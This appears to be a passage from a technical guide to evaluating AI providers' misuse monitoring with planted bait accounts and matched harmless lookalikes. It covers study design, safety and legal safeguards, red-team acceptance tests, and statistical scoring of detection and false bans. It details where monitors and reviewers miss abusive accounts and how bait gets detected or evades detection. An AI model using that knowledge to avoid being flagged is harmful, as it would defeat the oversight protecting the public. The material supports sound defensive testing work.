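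An inference provider could do much the same by adding invented cases to its reviewers' queue. This would be cheaper than running bait accounts, but it would not test the monitor, which could miss most real abusers even if reviewers judged every invented case correctly.

### People miss what they rarely see

Planted cases may also help reviewers do their job better. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

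Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

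The effect also occurs outside image searches. In Sawyer and Hancock (2018), people looking for malicious emails did worse when 1% of the emails were malicious than when 20% were. The effect could be smaller for reviews of suspicious accounts, because they are slower and more deliberate than glancing at an X-ray.

A provider could use planted cases to make abuse less rare in the queue. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 1,090 accounts, of which 90 were abusive. At ten minutes a case, raising the share of abusive cases would take this much extra work:

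| Share of abusive cases in the queue | Planted abusive cases needed | Extra review time |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0 | 0 hours |
| 20% | 160 | 27 hours |
| 50% | 910 | 152 hours |

Reaching 50% would nearly double the reviewers' work. An option that takes less work comes from a later series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007). Short practice sessions with common targets and feedback on people's answers helped them keep finding rare targets afterwards. A provider could start each shift with a few practice cases. Feedback would be especially useful to reviewers, who rarely learn whether the customers they cleared were innocent.

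Seeing a lot of planted abusers may lead a reviewer to ban more innocent customers. Wolfe and colleagues concluded that when targets are rare, people become less willing to say they have found one, but no worse at telling targets from other objects. Making targets more common reverses this reluctance, so people find more of them but also raise more false alarms. Including harmless lookalikes among the planted cases should help, and would let the provider measure whether false bans are rising.

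### What carries over to AI traffic

An outside tester can't identify failures as easily with AI providers. Esvelt knew that a company had failed when the DNA arrived. A tester who gets an answer from a model can't conclude that the provider missed anything, because the provider may have flagged the account and decided to monitor it without telling the customer. The tester can count bans and warnings, but only the provider knows which other accounts it flagged.

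A ban doesn't prove detection either, because the provider may have banned a bait account for using a disposable email address or a suspicious payment card, without noticing what the tester asked the model to do. Testers can adapt the solution in *Global Shell Games* by also running ordinary accounts with the same kind of email address and card. If the provider bans those just as often, it probably isn't reacting to the misuse.

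The 38 DNA companies made mostly separate decisions, so one company's suspicion was unlikely to affect the rest. At a single inference provider, however, reviewers who catch one of 50 bait accounts may notice that it shares a network address with the others and ban them all. That would be useful against a real criminal network, but it wouldn't show that the monitor could find 50 unrelated abusers.

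Another difference is that an officer judges a bag in seconds from a single image, while an account may look harmless until its third week. Bait accounts that test for slow abuse therefore have to run for weeks. Prompts cost little, so testers can afford many more attempts than GAO's one per platform.

Bait is also harder to make harmless when testing chatbots. An airport tester carries a fake bomb, and Global Witness can withdraw an advert before anyone sees it, but a model that answers a bait prompt about explosives may give real instructions. GAO had to keep its prompts and the details of its plans out of its report. Tests of account enforcement often don't need a harmful answer, because refused requests can also justify a flag.

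## Designing and running a bait test

Before opening any accounts, testers have to decide what they are testing, what the bait will look like and who will know about it. They also need permission and a way to stop the test if something goes wrong.

### Write down the claim

"Our monitoring stops fraud" is too vague to test. "We suspend accounts that seek help with fraud within 24 hours" is much better, but it still leaves several details open:

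- What counts as seeking help? Someone who asks how romance scams work may be a worried relative. Someone who wants a daily record of how much each victim can pay is probably running one.
- When do the 24 hours start? An account may do honest work for weeks, so the clock should start when its traffic first clearly shows misuse.
- Which responses count? A blocked answer or a warning isn't a suspension.
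- Which accounts does the claim cover? The provider may do worse with zero-retention customers or with traffic from a router.
- What result would refute it? A single miss refutes a claim about every account, so a claim about at least 80% of them is more useful.

The testers should write down the answers and give a dated copy to someone outside both teams, so nobody can change the pass mark after seeing the results.

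The claim should also fit the provider's own procedure. If a test required suspension within 24 hours, OpenAI would fail whenever it gave a business its usual seven days' warning. Seven days may be too long, but critics can argue that without running a bait test.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar approach to testing safeguards in general. Its imaginary developer starts with the claim that the safeguards keep the risk below a stated level, then breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support or refute. Two of these claims are that the test requests represent what real abusers would ask and that the testers are, on average, more competent than the abusers. A bait test depends on similar assumptions, so the testers should write them down too.

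### Choose the unit

If the claim is about accounts, such as how often the provider suspends them, each account counts as one trial, even if it sends fifty prompts.

Single prompts are the easiest bait to run. Testers can send hundreds and measure how often a classifier flags them, but they learn little about what happens after a flag. A planted session also tests monitors that analyze a whole conversation. An account with a history takes weeks to run, but it can test the provider's ability to link activity across sessions, its reviewers and its enforcement together.

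Each trial needs a new account. The provider may watch an account more closely after flagging it once, which would make a second project on that account easier to catch.

### Choose the misuse types and difficulty levels

Published cases are a good source of misuse types, and people who investigate each type should help write its bait. Adding types makes the test broader but leaves fewer accounts for each. With 60 bait accounts, four types get 15 each, while ten types get only six each.

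Testers should define difficulty by how much a careful reader would have to see to recognise the misuse. Three levels are enough for most tests:

- Open: one request states the harmful purpose.
- Session: the purpose becomes clear only from a whole conversation.
- Account: the purpose becomes clear only from several conversations over some weeks.

Defining hard bait as whatever the current monitor misses would be a mistake, because the monitor would then do badly on hard bait by definition and the difficulty levels would change with every update.

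The open level is worth including because it can reveal that a monitor isn't running on some of the traffic at all, which a better classifier would not fix. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found faults of this kind when it tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), some product settings let harmful content go in or out without triggering moderation.

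Before the test, a few independent experts should read each planned bait account alongside the provider's rules. If they can't agree that the whole account breaks the rules, it isn't fair to blame the provider for missing it.

### Give each bait account a harmless lookalike

Each bait account should have a lookalike with the same type of customer, payment method, model and amount of traffic. Only the purpose should differ. If the bait account imitates a scam office that translates messages to its victims, the lookalike could be a real matchmaking agency that translates messages between its members.

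Matching bait accounts with lookalikes helps testers work out what the provider reacted to. If it suspends 40 of 60 bait accounts and 2 of 60 lookalikes, it is probably responding to the misuse. If it suspends 40 of each, it may be reacting to the topic or to how the testers set up the accounts.

The experts should confirm that the provider's rules allow what the lookalikes do. For example, if a lookalike did the kind of professional security testing that Anthropic deliberately blocks, the block wouldn't count as an error. Testers can also measure the burden on those professionals, but they should report it separately from errors.

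Lookalikes also have to resemble abusive accounts closely enough to cause false alarms. An account that asks for cake recipes does little to test how the provider treats a security student. People who work in the field can suggest harmless requests that would alarm an outsider.

### Make the accounts believable

A provider may distrust a two-day-old account regardless of the requests it sends. Real abusers use both new accounts and old ones, some of them stolen, so the bait accounts should vary in age. Testers may have to open some of them months in advance.

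Each account also needs a working payment method and a plausible level of spending. Testers should not use forged documents or other people's cards, because that could itself be a crime. Instead, the few people at the provider who know about the test can approve cards and test identities that look ordinary to everyone else.

The ordinary traffic around a bait account's suspicious requests takes the most work to create. If every third request concerned malware, the account would be much easier to detect than customers like the drone developers, who mostly did ordinary freelance jobs.

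Real customers also ask follow-up questions, misspell things, complain when the model refuses and take days off. An AI model can write some of this traffic, but it may write in the same style for every account. Using the account for real work, such as a translation job, is often better because it produces ordinary traffic without anyone having to invent it.

Testers can check whether the bait is realistic before they start. Someone who investigates abuse for the provider, and who won't review cases during the test, reads 20 bait histories mixed with 20 from banned accounts and tries to identify which are bait. Guessing would give about 20 right answers out of 40. If the investigator gets 35 right, the testers should find out what gave the bait away and rewrite it. Passing this check doesn't prove that the bait resembles abusers the provider missed, because the check compares it only with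 those the provider caught.

### How bait gives itself away

Mistakes in the bait can make the detection rate too high or too low.

| Mistake | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Copying prompts from a public benchmark | The monitor may have trained on them, so the detection rate is too high |
| Sending bursts from one network address | The provider links the accounts, and one catch exposes the rest |
| Opening all the accounts on the same day | The provider may suspend them as a batch, whatever they ask for |
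| Using staff accounts | The monitor may exempt them, or a reviewer may dismiss the flag, so the detection rate is too low |
| Reusing bait from an earlier test | Engineers may have trained the monitor on it |
| Giving the lookalikes duller work than real customers do | The false-positive rate is too low |

Testers can avoid most of these links by writing new prompts, opening the accounts at different times and having several people run them from different places, but some links will remain. If the provider finds one account and then traces five others through a shared payment card, the testers should record that it found one through its activity and five through the link.

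Reviewers could also learn about the upcoming test through the office, for example from an invoice for 120 accounts or a meeting called "bait test". Only the few people who need the list of accounts should have it.

### Blind and announced tests

If reviewers know that a test is running, they will probably read more carefully and suspend accounts more readily. The result then shows their best work, and some innocent customers may lose their accounts. In a blind test, reviewers don't know that a test is running, so the result should be closer to their normal performance.

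Announced tests are still useful for finding basic faults, such as flags that don't reach the queue, account history that the reviewer can't see, or a suspension button that doesn't work. A provider could run a small announced test, fix the faults it finds, and then run a blind test.

The engineers who set the monitor's threshold should not know about a blind test either, because they might make the monitor more sensitive during the test. Someone who doesn't know which accounts are bait should settle unclear outcomes, such as whether a vague email counts as a warning.

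Reviewers may reasonably resent being tested in secret. A fair compromise is to tell them that planted cases can appear at any time, without announcing dates, and to promise not to punish anyone for the results. If planted cases are rare, reviewers still have good reason to treat each case as real.

### Inside and outside testers

A provider's own staff can run a bait test cheaply and see every flag, including those that lead to no visible action. But if the people who built the monitor also write the bait, they will probably base it on kinds of abuse they already thought of. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends separating the people who build the safeguards from the red team, which attacks the system to test it. The red team can be a group inside the company or an outside partner, and it gets extra advantages to make up for the greater effort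 a real attacker might put in.

Outside testers are more independent but see less unless the provider helps. OpenAI gave AISI unusually deep access, including unreleased versions of its safeguards and the written reasoning of its monitor models. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and some led OpenAI to fix how it enforced its policies.

OpenAI also switched off its account bans for AISI, so that the testers could keep working. By the end, finding an attack that worked against the whole system took sophisticated methods and set off many flags along the way. AISI concluded that a real attacker would probably trigger flags and eventually a ban. That is a reasonable inference, but the test didn't check it, because the bans were off. A bait test leaves them on. (Clymer and colleagues would measure bans in a separate test.)

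Anthropic has also let government testers attack its classifiers before and after release, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

It is probably best for outsiders to design the bait and keep the list of planted accounts, while a few insiders supply the provider's records of flags and actions. The provider could be tempted to alter those records to look better once it knew which accounts were planted. To prevent this, it can deposit an encrypted copy of each day's log with an outside auditor before the testers reveal the list. The log needs account numbers, times and decisions, but no customer's text.

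### Greenblatt's acceptance test

Greenblatt's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* proposes a test that a lab's biology monitoring should pass. A red team that includes experts in both biology and language models tries to make about 50 varied requests for help with bioterrorism. The lab passes if the team has a very high probability of being caught before it finishes. The lab should repeat the test with several different teams.

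The red team knows the system's broad design, including that several monitors check each request and people read the most suspicious ones, but may not know unpublished details. It can also build a copy of the system from open models and rehearse against it, as a well-prepared attacker might.

This is a harder standard than Greenblatt's main calculation, because the lab has only half as many chances to catch the abuser. Under the same assumptions, its probability of success falls from 99.4% to 92.3%. To raise that to 99%, it would need to catch about 8.8% of harmful requests instead of 5%:

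1 − (1 − 0.088)^50 ≈ 0.99

The requests have to vary because a monitor might catch or miss all 50 versions of one question for the same reason.

A team's 50 requests count as one attempt, and the lab either catches the team or doesn't. Testing only a few teams therefore can't show that the lab has a very high probability of catching one. A lab that catches 80% of such teams would still have about a 51% chance of catching three out of three. Greenblatt doesn't say how many teams to test or define "very high", so a lab that adopts the test should decide both in advance.

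Tests by expert teams show how well the monitoring detects unusually capable abusers. Most abusers in the published cases were less capable, so a provider also needs bait modelled on them. This bait can't replace the expert tests, because a provider that catches clumsy fraudsters could still miss experts.

### Rules that keep the test safe

The testers don't need to receive dangerous answers, so for subjects such as biological weapons, the provider's software can show the answer to the monitors and send the tester a refusal instead. The testers record only the time, the request and whether the model itself refused. Fraud bait should involve invented victims, and malware bait should stay inside a simulated network that the testers own. Nobody should send the fraudulent messages or run the malware outside that network.

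Some requests are illegal even in a test. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be a crime in some jurisdictions, whatever the purpose, especially with image and video generators. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists requesting a fake intimate image of an adult as an offence.

Keeping evidence can be a crime too. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that few gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, although possessing or submitting even one example may be illegal. The paper's own reporting form asks about such material at the start and directs people to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting it.

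Testers should therefore leave this material out unless they have specific legal authority. A provider can still test part of its response by adding the hash of a harmless picture to its list of known abuse images, uploading that picture from a planted account, and checking whether the software raises an alarm. This shows whether the matching works, but not whether a classifier would recognise a new abuse image.

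At least three named people should each have the power to stop the test immediately, and one of them should be reachable at any hour. They should stop it if:

- the model gives a tester dangerous information;
- the provider is about to suspend a real customer because of a link to a planted account;
- the test is delaying work on a real emergency.

The testers must also make sure that no false report reaches the police. A reviewer who decides to report a bait account has done the job correctly, so the testers should record the decision but block the report. Software can check each outgoing report against the sealed list of bait accounts in seconds. The check must not hold back reports on real customers, because someone could die as a result of the delay. It should also cover reports to child-protection bodies and the warnings that providers share with each other.

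After the test, the provider has to remove the bait from its records. If it trains the next monitor on the planted accounts, that monitor may learn to recognise the testers' style, and the next test will then overstate how well it detects real abuse. The bait would also distort misuse statistics. In the earlier example with 80 correct bans, banning 40 bait accounts as well would make abuse appear to have risen by half. The provider should also clear the testers' cards and addresses from its block lists and restore any real customer it suspended because of the test.

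### Permission can spoil the test

Most inference providers forbid some of what a bait account does, so testers need permission. OpenRouter requires prior approval for any attempt to make a model behave in ways that break its terms. If testers test without approval, OpenRouter may restrict their access to models or ban them from the platform, and the companies that run the models may ban them too.

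Applicants email OpenRouter a description of the research, the models and providers they want to test, the techniques they will use and a timeline. Approval usually takes about five business days, and OpenRouter can refuse.

OpenRouter uses the approval to coordinate with those companies and to prevent the tester's account from being flagged. That helps someone who is testing whether a model will refuse. But a bait test measures whether the account gets flagged, so a test with an approved account would not show whether the detection works.

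The testers can ask the provider to permit the project but treat the bait accounts like any others. The agreement would state the dates, the types of misuse and the maximum number of accounts, and a lawyer or one senior manager would hold the list of accounts. The provider would promise not to sue the testers or ban their normal work accounts, and to undo any penalties when the test ends.

If the traffic passes through several companies, each of them should agree to the test. A host that sees bait from a router might penalise the router or the router's other customers. Giving each planted account its own end-user identifier would let the host act against that account alone.

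Private researchers who test without telling the companies, as GAO did, take a greater risk than a government body. They could lose their accounts, and a company might try to sue them under US law for using its computers without authorisation.

### The safe-harbour proposal and what followed

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two commitments to protect good-faith researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for testing and reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and reinstates any it suspends by mistake.

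In return, researchers would have to test only permitted systems, avoid disrupting the service, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would also have to keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers and give them access, to stop companies from favouring friendly ones. Those bodies would be responsible for any misuse.

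The researchers had some reason to worry, because they knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One suspended user, the artist Reid Southen, had shown that Midjourney's image generator could produce near copies of copyrighted pictures. Southen told VentureBeat that Midjourney had banned him three times, costing him almost $300, and that the first ban came within eight hours.

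For a bait test, the promise to reinstate accounts is more useful than the promise not to penalise them, because the testers want the provider to suspend the bait. They only need to know that the suspension won't affect them afterwards.

Progress since then has been slow. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover some academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

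In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research that other companies can adopt. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour builds on a 2022 US Justice Department policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. It covers AI safety research as well as security research. A provider would have to adopt it before testers could rely on it.

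Reporting what a test finds is also harder than it should be. Only three of the 12 reporting systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey accept anonymous reports, and researchers often didn't know which system to use. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to many companies and public bodies at once, but they still consider safe harbours essential.

A company can promise not to sue testers, but only a change in the law or in prosecutors' policy can protect them from criminal charges.

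### The UK's law on testing for child abuse material

The UK has begun to make such a change. According to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the law made it illegal or legally risky for companies to test whether an AI system could produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. Developers therefore couldn't check whether their safeguards worked.

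Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a government minister create a legal defence for authorised testers. The UK government plans to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The government could charge them fees, set conditions, and make breaking those conditions a crime punishable by a fine. A minister promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

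The law also matters to providers that offer only text models. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explains that the defence can extend to tests for advice on grooming children. The offences the defence can cover include possessing a written guide to child abuse.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only lets the minister make regulations, which Parliament must approve. As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have made any, so testers have no new defence.

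Even with regulations, a bait test might not count as testing under the Act. The Act defines testing as finding out whether technology was made for, or could be used for, creating prohibited material. A bait test checks whether a company notices a customer who tries to create it. A test that checked both might be covered, but testers would need legal advice and explicit authorisation first.

### A plan with 60 bait accounts and 60 lookalikes

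Suppose a provider wants to test this claim: "We suspend at least 80% of accounts that seek help with four kinds of misuse within 24 hours of clear evidence, and no more than 5% of similar honest accounts." To pass, the provider must suspend at least 48 of the 60 bait accounts in time and no more than three of the 60 honest lookalikes.

The testers choose four kinds of misuse from the published cases. For each kind, they set up five bait accounts at each of the three difficulty levels, for a total of 60 accounts.

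| Misuse | Bait account | Matching lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The back office of a romance scam with invented victims | A matchmaking agency that translates messages for its members |
| Malware | A programmer building a harmful tool for use in a simulated network | A student doing coursework on computer security |
| Covert influence | A team writing posts for invented voters | An agency writing openly branded adverts in batches |
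| Export-control evasion | A buyer trying to get restricted parts for an invented factory | A buyer ordering ordinary industrial parts |

Before the test begins, lawyers agree on permission for it, and three experts check all 120 plans against the provider's rules. Five people at the provider know about the test. Three of them can stop it, one runs the check on police reports, and one collects the logs. The testers open the accounts over several days.

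| Week | Bait accounts | Lookalikes | People who know about the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Ordinary work only | Ordinary work only | Look for suspensions caused by the way testers set up the accounts |
| 3–6 | Ten open-level or session-level accounts start their suspicious work each week; all 20 account-level projects run throughout | Each does its matching work on the same days as its bait account | Check outgoing reports and watch for harm to real customers |
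| 7 | Ordinary work only | Ordinary work only | Wait for late reviews |
| 8 | Accounts close | Accounts close | Collect the logs and remove the bait from the provider's records |

The first two weeks serve as a control. If the provider suspends ten accounts before any of them has done anything suspicious, it is reacting to their payment details or some other part of the setup. The testers should fix the problem and replace those accounts before week 3.

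In one of the account-level fraud projects, the account submits ordinary business letters for translation for two weeks. In week 3, it submits friendly messages from staff to people they have met online, as a matchmaking agency might. In week 4, it requests a table of what each person earns. In week 5, it requests a daily report on how much money each worker has taken and from whom. The account's lookalike submits similar messages for translation, but its tables contain membership fees and renewal dates.

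After the test, the experts read the account's requests without knowing what the provider did. They decide that the evidence became clear with the first daily report, at 10:00 on a Tuesday. According to the logs, the provider flagged the account at 10:02, reviewed it at 16:30 and suspended it at 09:15 on Wednesday. The suspension came 23 hours and 15 minutes after the evidence became clear, so the provider narrowly met its claim. If the reviewer had also prepared a police report, the check would have stopped the report, and the testers would have recorded the decision.

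If each account sent 20 requests every working day for seven weeks, the test would generate 84,000 requests. If open-level accounts sent three suspicious requests each, session-level accounts 12 and account-level accounts 20, there would be 700 suspicious requests, or about 1.7% of the bait accounts' traffic. At 2,000 tokens a request and an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, all the traffic would cost $840. Staff time would cost far more, since eight hours' work on each account comes to 960 hours, or about six months for one person.

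The provider's reviewers would also spend 20 hours on the planted accounts if the monitor flagged each one once and each review took ten minutes. Spreading the accounts over four weeks limits delays to real cases and makes a sudden rise in flags less likely to reveal the test.

Eight weeks is too short to test for some kinds of abuse, such as the theft of a long-standing customer's key. The plan also gives only five accounts to each combination of misuse type and difficulty, so the testers shouldn't read much into a difference between, say, four catches and three.

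In the last week, the testers reveal the list, and the auditor releases the matching entries from the deposited logs. The testers delete any harmful text they still hold. They should then tell the reviewers what happened, before the reviewers hear about it from someone else.

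## Scoring a bait test

Suppose the provider has suspended 30 of the 60 bait accounts by the end of the eight-week plan. Its detection rate is 50%, but the provider can't tell from that figure where its process failed on the other 30 accounts or how much of the result is due to chance.

### Where the provider lost 30 accounts

The deposited logs let the testers follow each account through four stages. For each stage, the last column of the table shows what the end-to-end detection rate would be if the provider fixed that stage completely and the other stages still passed the same share of accounts.

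| Stage | Accounts that got through | Share of previous stage | Lost here | Detection rate after a perfect repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the account | 48 of 60 | 80% | 12 | 62.5% |
| Reviewer opens the case | 45 of 48 | 94% | 3 | 53% |
| Reviewer confirms misuse | 36 of 45 | 80% | 9 | 62.5% |
| Provider suspends the account | 30 of 36 | 83% | 6 | 60% |

The monitor missed the most accounts, but fixing it would help no more than fixing the reviewers' errors. If the monitor flagged the 12 accounts it missed, reviewers would still wrongly clear some of them. They might clear a larger share than usual, because accounts that a monitor misses are probably harder to judge.

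The provider should fix the last stage first. In six cases a reviewer confirmed misuse but nobody suspended the account, perhaps because a ticket got lost or two teams each expected the other to act. Fixing this would raise the detection rate to 60% without flagging any more innocent customers. Lowering the monitor's threshold would flag more innocent customers, and relaxing the standard of proof would lead reviewers to confirm more of those flags.

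A provider could also make this result look better by counting flags as detections. The monitor flagged 80% of the bait accounts, which matches the pass mark in the provider's claim, but that pass mark was for suspensions.

### How much of the 50% could be luck

Another 60 accounts of the same kind might have produced 26 suspensions or 35. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures it in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval works well for small tests:

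interval = [np + z²/2 ± z√(np(1 − p) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

Here n is the number of bait accounts, p is the share suspended, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 30 out of 60:

(30 + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(15 + 0.96)) / 63.84 = 0.38 to 0.62

The true rate could plausibly be between 38% and 62%, far below the 80% the provider claimed.

The textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but fails when a provider suspends all or nearly all of the accounts. If the provider suspended all 60, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, even though a sample of 60 can't rule out a lower true rate. The Wilson interval would run from 94% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In its simulations with 100 items, the textbook formula's 95% intervals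 contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

The rates for individual stages are uncertain too, especially for the later stages, which fewer accounts reach. The interval is 68% to 88% for the monitor, 66% to 89% for the reviewers' decisions and 68% to 92% for the final suspension. Because these intervals overlap so much, the test can't establish which of the three is weakest, and the provider should also consider what each repair would cost.

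### How many bait accounts to plant

The earlier formula for checking a target false-positive rate also works for bait, with the miss rate in place of the false-positive rate. If the provider catches every bait account, 59 accounts support a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, and 299 support at least 99%. A provider that truly caught only 95% of such accounts would have less than a 5% chance of catching 59 out of 59. Each miss raises the number required:

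| Bait accounts missed | Accounts needed to support at least 95% | Accounts needed to support at least 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Testers have to choose the number of accounts in advance. If they keep adding accounts after each miss until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

Most providers will miss some bait, so testers may care more about how precisely they can measure the detection rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives sample sizes for this. If the true rate is 80%, about 61 accounts are enough to measure it to within 10 percentage points, 245 to within 5, and 983 to within 2.5. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many accounts.

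In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) aimed to collect about 100 confirmed faults so they could measure how many their software detected, but they struggled to find that many. If 10% of transcripts contained a fault, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100 faults. Bait testers avoid this problem because they plant the cases themselves.

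Showing that a repair worked takes more accounts than measuring the detection rate once. If fixing the reviewers' decisions raised the rate from 50% to 62.5%, the provider would need about 250 accounts in each of two tests to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The difference in sample size is much larger for rare events. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 harmless answers in a row are enough to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts for each of the two models compared.

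### Sixty accounts from one template

These calculations assume that each bait account is a separate test of the provider. If testers make 60 accounts from one fraud story by changing only the names and amounts, the monitor may catch all 60 because they contain a phrase it flags, or miss all 60 because they don't. As *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, a group of items that always give the same result counts as a single observation. Catching all 60 copies would then support a detection rate of at least 5%, instead of the 95% that 60 separate tests would support.

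Accounts from the same template usually agree only partly. The "design effect" estimates how much information the overlap costs:

effective number of accounts = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of accounts per template. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if accounts from the same template have results no more alike than those of any other accounts, and 1 if they always have the same result.

Suppose the testers wrote one template for each of the 12 combinations of misuse type and difficulty, and made five accounts from each. If ρ, the correlation between results for accounts from the same template, is 0.3, the 60 accounts give as much information as 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 27, independent accounts. Anglin recommends a further correction for having few groups, which lowers this to about 22. The confidence interval around a 50% detection rate then widens from 38–62% to 31–69%.

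The loss can be large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 2,400 answers by giving the models each prompt 20 times. The answers to any one prompt were so alike that all 2,400 held about as much information as 407 independent answers. Testers with a fixed budget will usually learn more from writing a new template than from making more copies of an old one.

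### How long detection takes

The provider promised to suspend accounts within 24 hours of clear evidence, so the testers also have to score its speed:

| Time since clear evidence | Bait accounts suspended | Share of all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 | 10% |
| 24 hours | 22 | 37% |
| 7 days | 28 | 47% |
| End of test | 30 | 50% |

Measured against its own claim, the provider's detection rate is 37%, not 50%.

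The shares use all 60 accounts, including the 30 the provider never suspended. An average over only the suspended accounts would fall each time the provider gave up on a slow case, making its results look better.

The logs can also show how long each step took. In the romance-scam example, the monitor took two minutes, so a faster one could have saved no more than that. The case then waited six hours and 28 minutes for a reviewer, and another 16 hours and 45 minutes passed before the suspension.

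### Harmful answers before suspension

A suspension does little good if the abuser already has what they wanted. Suppose two providers each suspend 30 of 60 accounts. Each account attempts 20 harmful requests, and the model answers all of them until the account is suspended. The first provider suspends accounts after one harmful answer and the second after 15. Both have a detection rate of 50%, but the first prevents 570 of the 1,200 harmful answers and the second only 150.

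Conversely, if a provider's model refuses every harmful request, the provider may never suspend the account. Testers should record this as a miss by the account monitoring, but also report that the account obtained nothing. For dangerous subjects, they can count the model's answers that the test's software withheld.

Software that counts harmful answers will probably miss some. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated grader with human labels on 600 attempts to get around models' safeguards. The grader missed 23.6% of the successful attempts, including 33% of those in biology and 11.4% of those in cyber. At the overall rate, a count of 76 harmful answers would mean about 100 actual ones, if the grader counted no harmless answers as harmful. People should check a sample of the answers for each type of misuse, because the overall rate is too low for biology and too high for cyber.

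### Scoring the lookalikes

The testers score the 60 harmless lookalikes at the same stages. Suppose the monitor flags nine, reviewers wrongly confirm three as misuse and the provider suspends two. The reviewers corrected six of the monitor's nine mistakes, so if they confirmed misuse more readily, more innocent customers could lose their accounts.

The provider suspended two of the 60 lookalikes, or 3.3%, which meets its target of no more than three. But the Wilson interval runs from 1% to 11%, so the true rate could still be above 5%. A provider that wrongly suspended 10% of such customers would still have about a 14% chance of meeting the target. With 60 lookalikes, only zero suspensions would support a rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

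Testers should also count warnings, blocked answers and other penalties short of suspension. Outside testers may not notice all of these, because a provider can slow an account down or send its requests to a weaker model without announcing it. Mohl and colleagues work out how imperfect checking affects the sample size needed. About 59 clean cases can rule out a 5% fault rate if the checker notices every fault, but it takes about 119 if the checker notices only half.

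The provider suspended 30 bait accounts and two lookalikes, so 94% of its suspensions in the test were correct. This figure doesn't estimate its precision on real traffic, where far fewer than half of accounts are abusive.

### The mix of easy and hard bait

Suppose a provider catches 90% of easy bait and 20% of hard bait. If half the bait is easy, it scores 55%. If 80% of real abusers behave like the hard bait, it catches far fewer of them:

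0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

The testers could have produced any score from 20% to 90% by changing the mix of difficulty levels. A single average therefore means little unless the testers also publish the detection rate for each level, so that readers can weight the rates by their own estimate of the real mix.

Ban records overstate the share of abusers who are easy to catch. If 20 of 100 real abusers were easy to catch and 80 were hard, this provider would ban 18 of the easy ones and 16 of the hard ones. Easy cases would make up more than half of its bans, although they are only a fifth of the abusers.

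The provider can correct for this by dividing the number of bans at each level by the bait detection rate for that level. This gives 18 / 0.9 = 20 easy abusers and 16 / 0.2 = 80 hard ones. The correction works only if the bait resembles the real abusers at each level and the detection rates are accurate. If the 20% came from catching four of 20 hard bait accounts, its confidence interval would be 8% to 42%, and the estimate of 80 hard abusers could be from about 38 to 200. Since most of the uncertainty comes from the hard level, the testers should plant more accounts there.

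Kaur compared public benchmarks with real traffic and found that prompts in two well-known sets of harmful requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary users' queries. Kaur could not compare them with real attackers' prompts, because there appears to be no large public collection of those. A provider has records of real abuse, but mostly from the abusers it caught.

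### Capture-recapture as a cross-check

A provider can estimate how many abusers it has missed without planting bait accounts, using an idea biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

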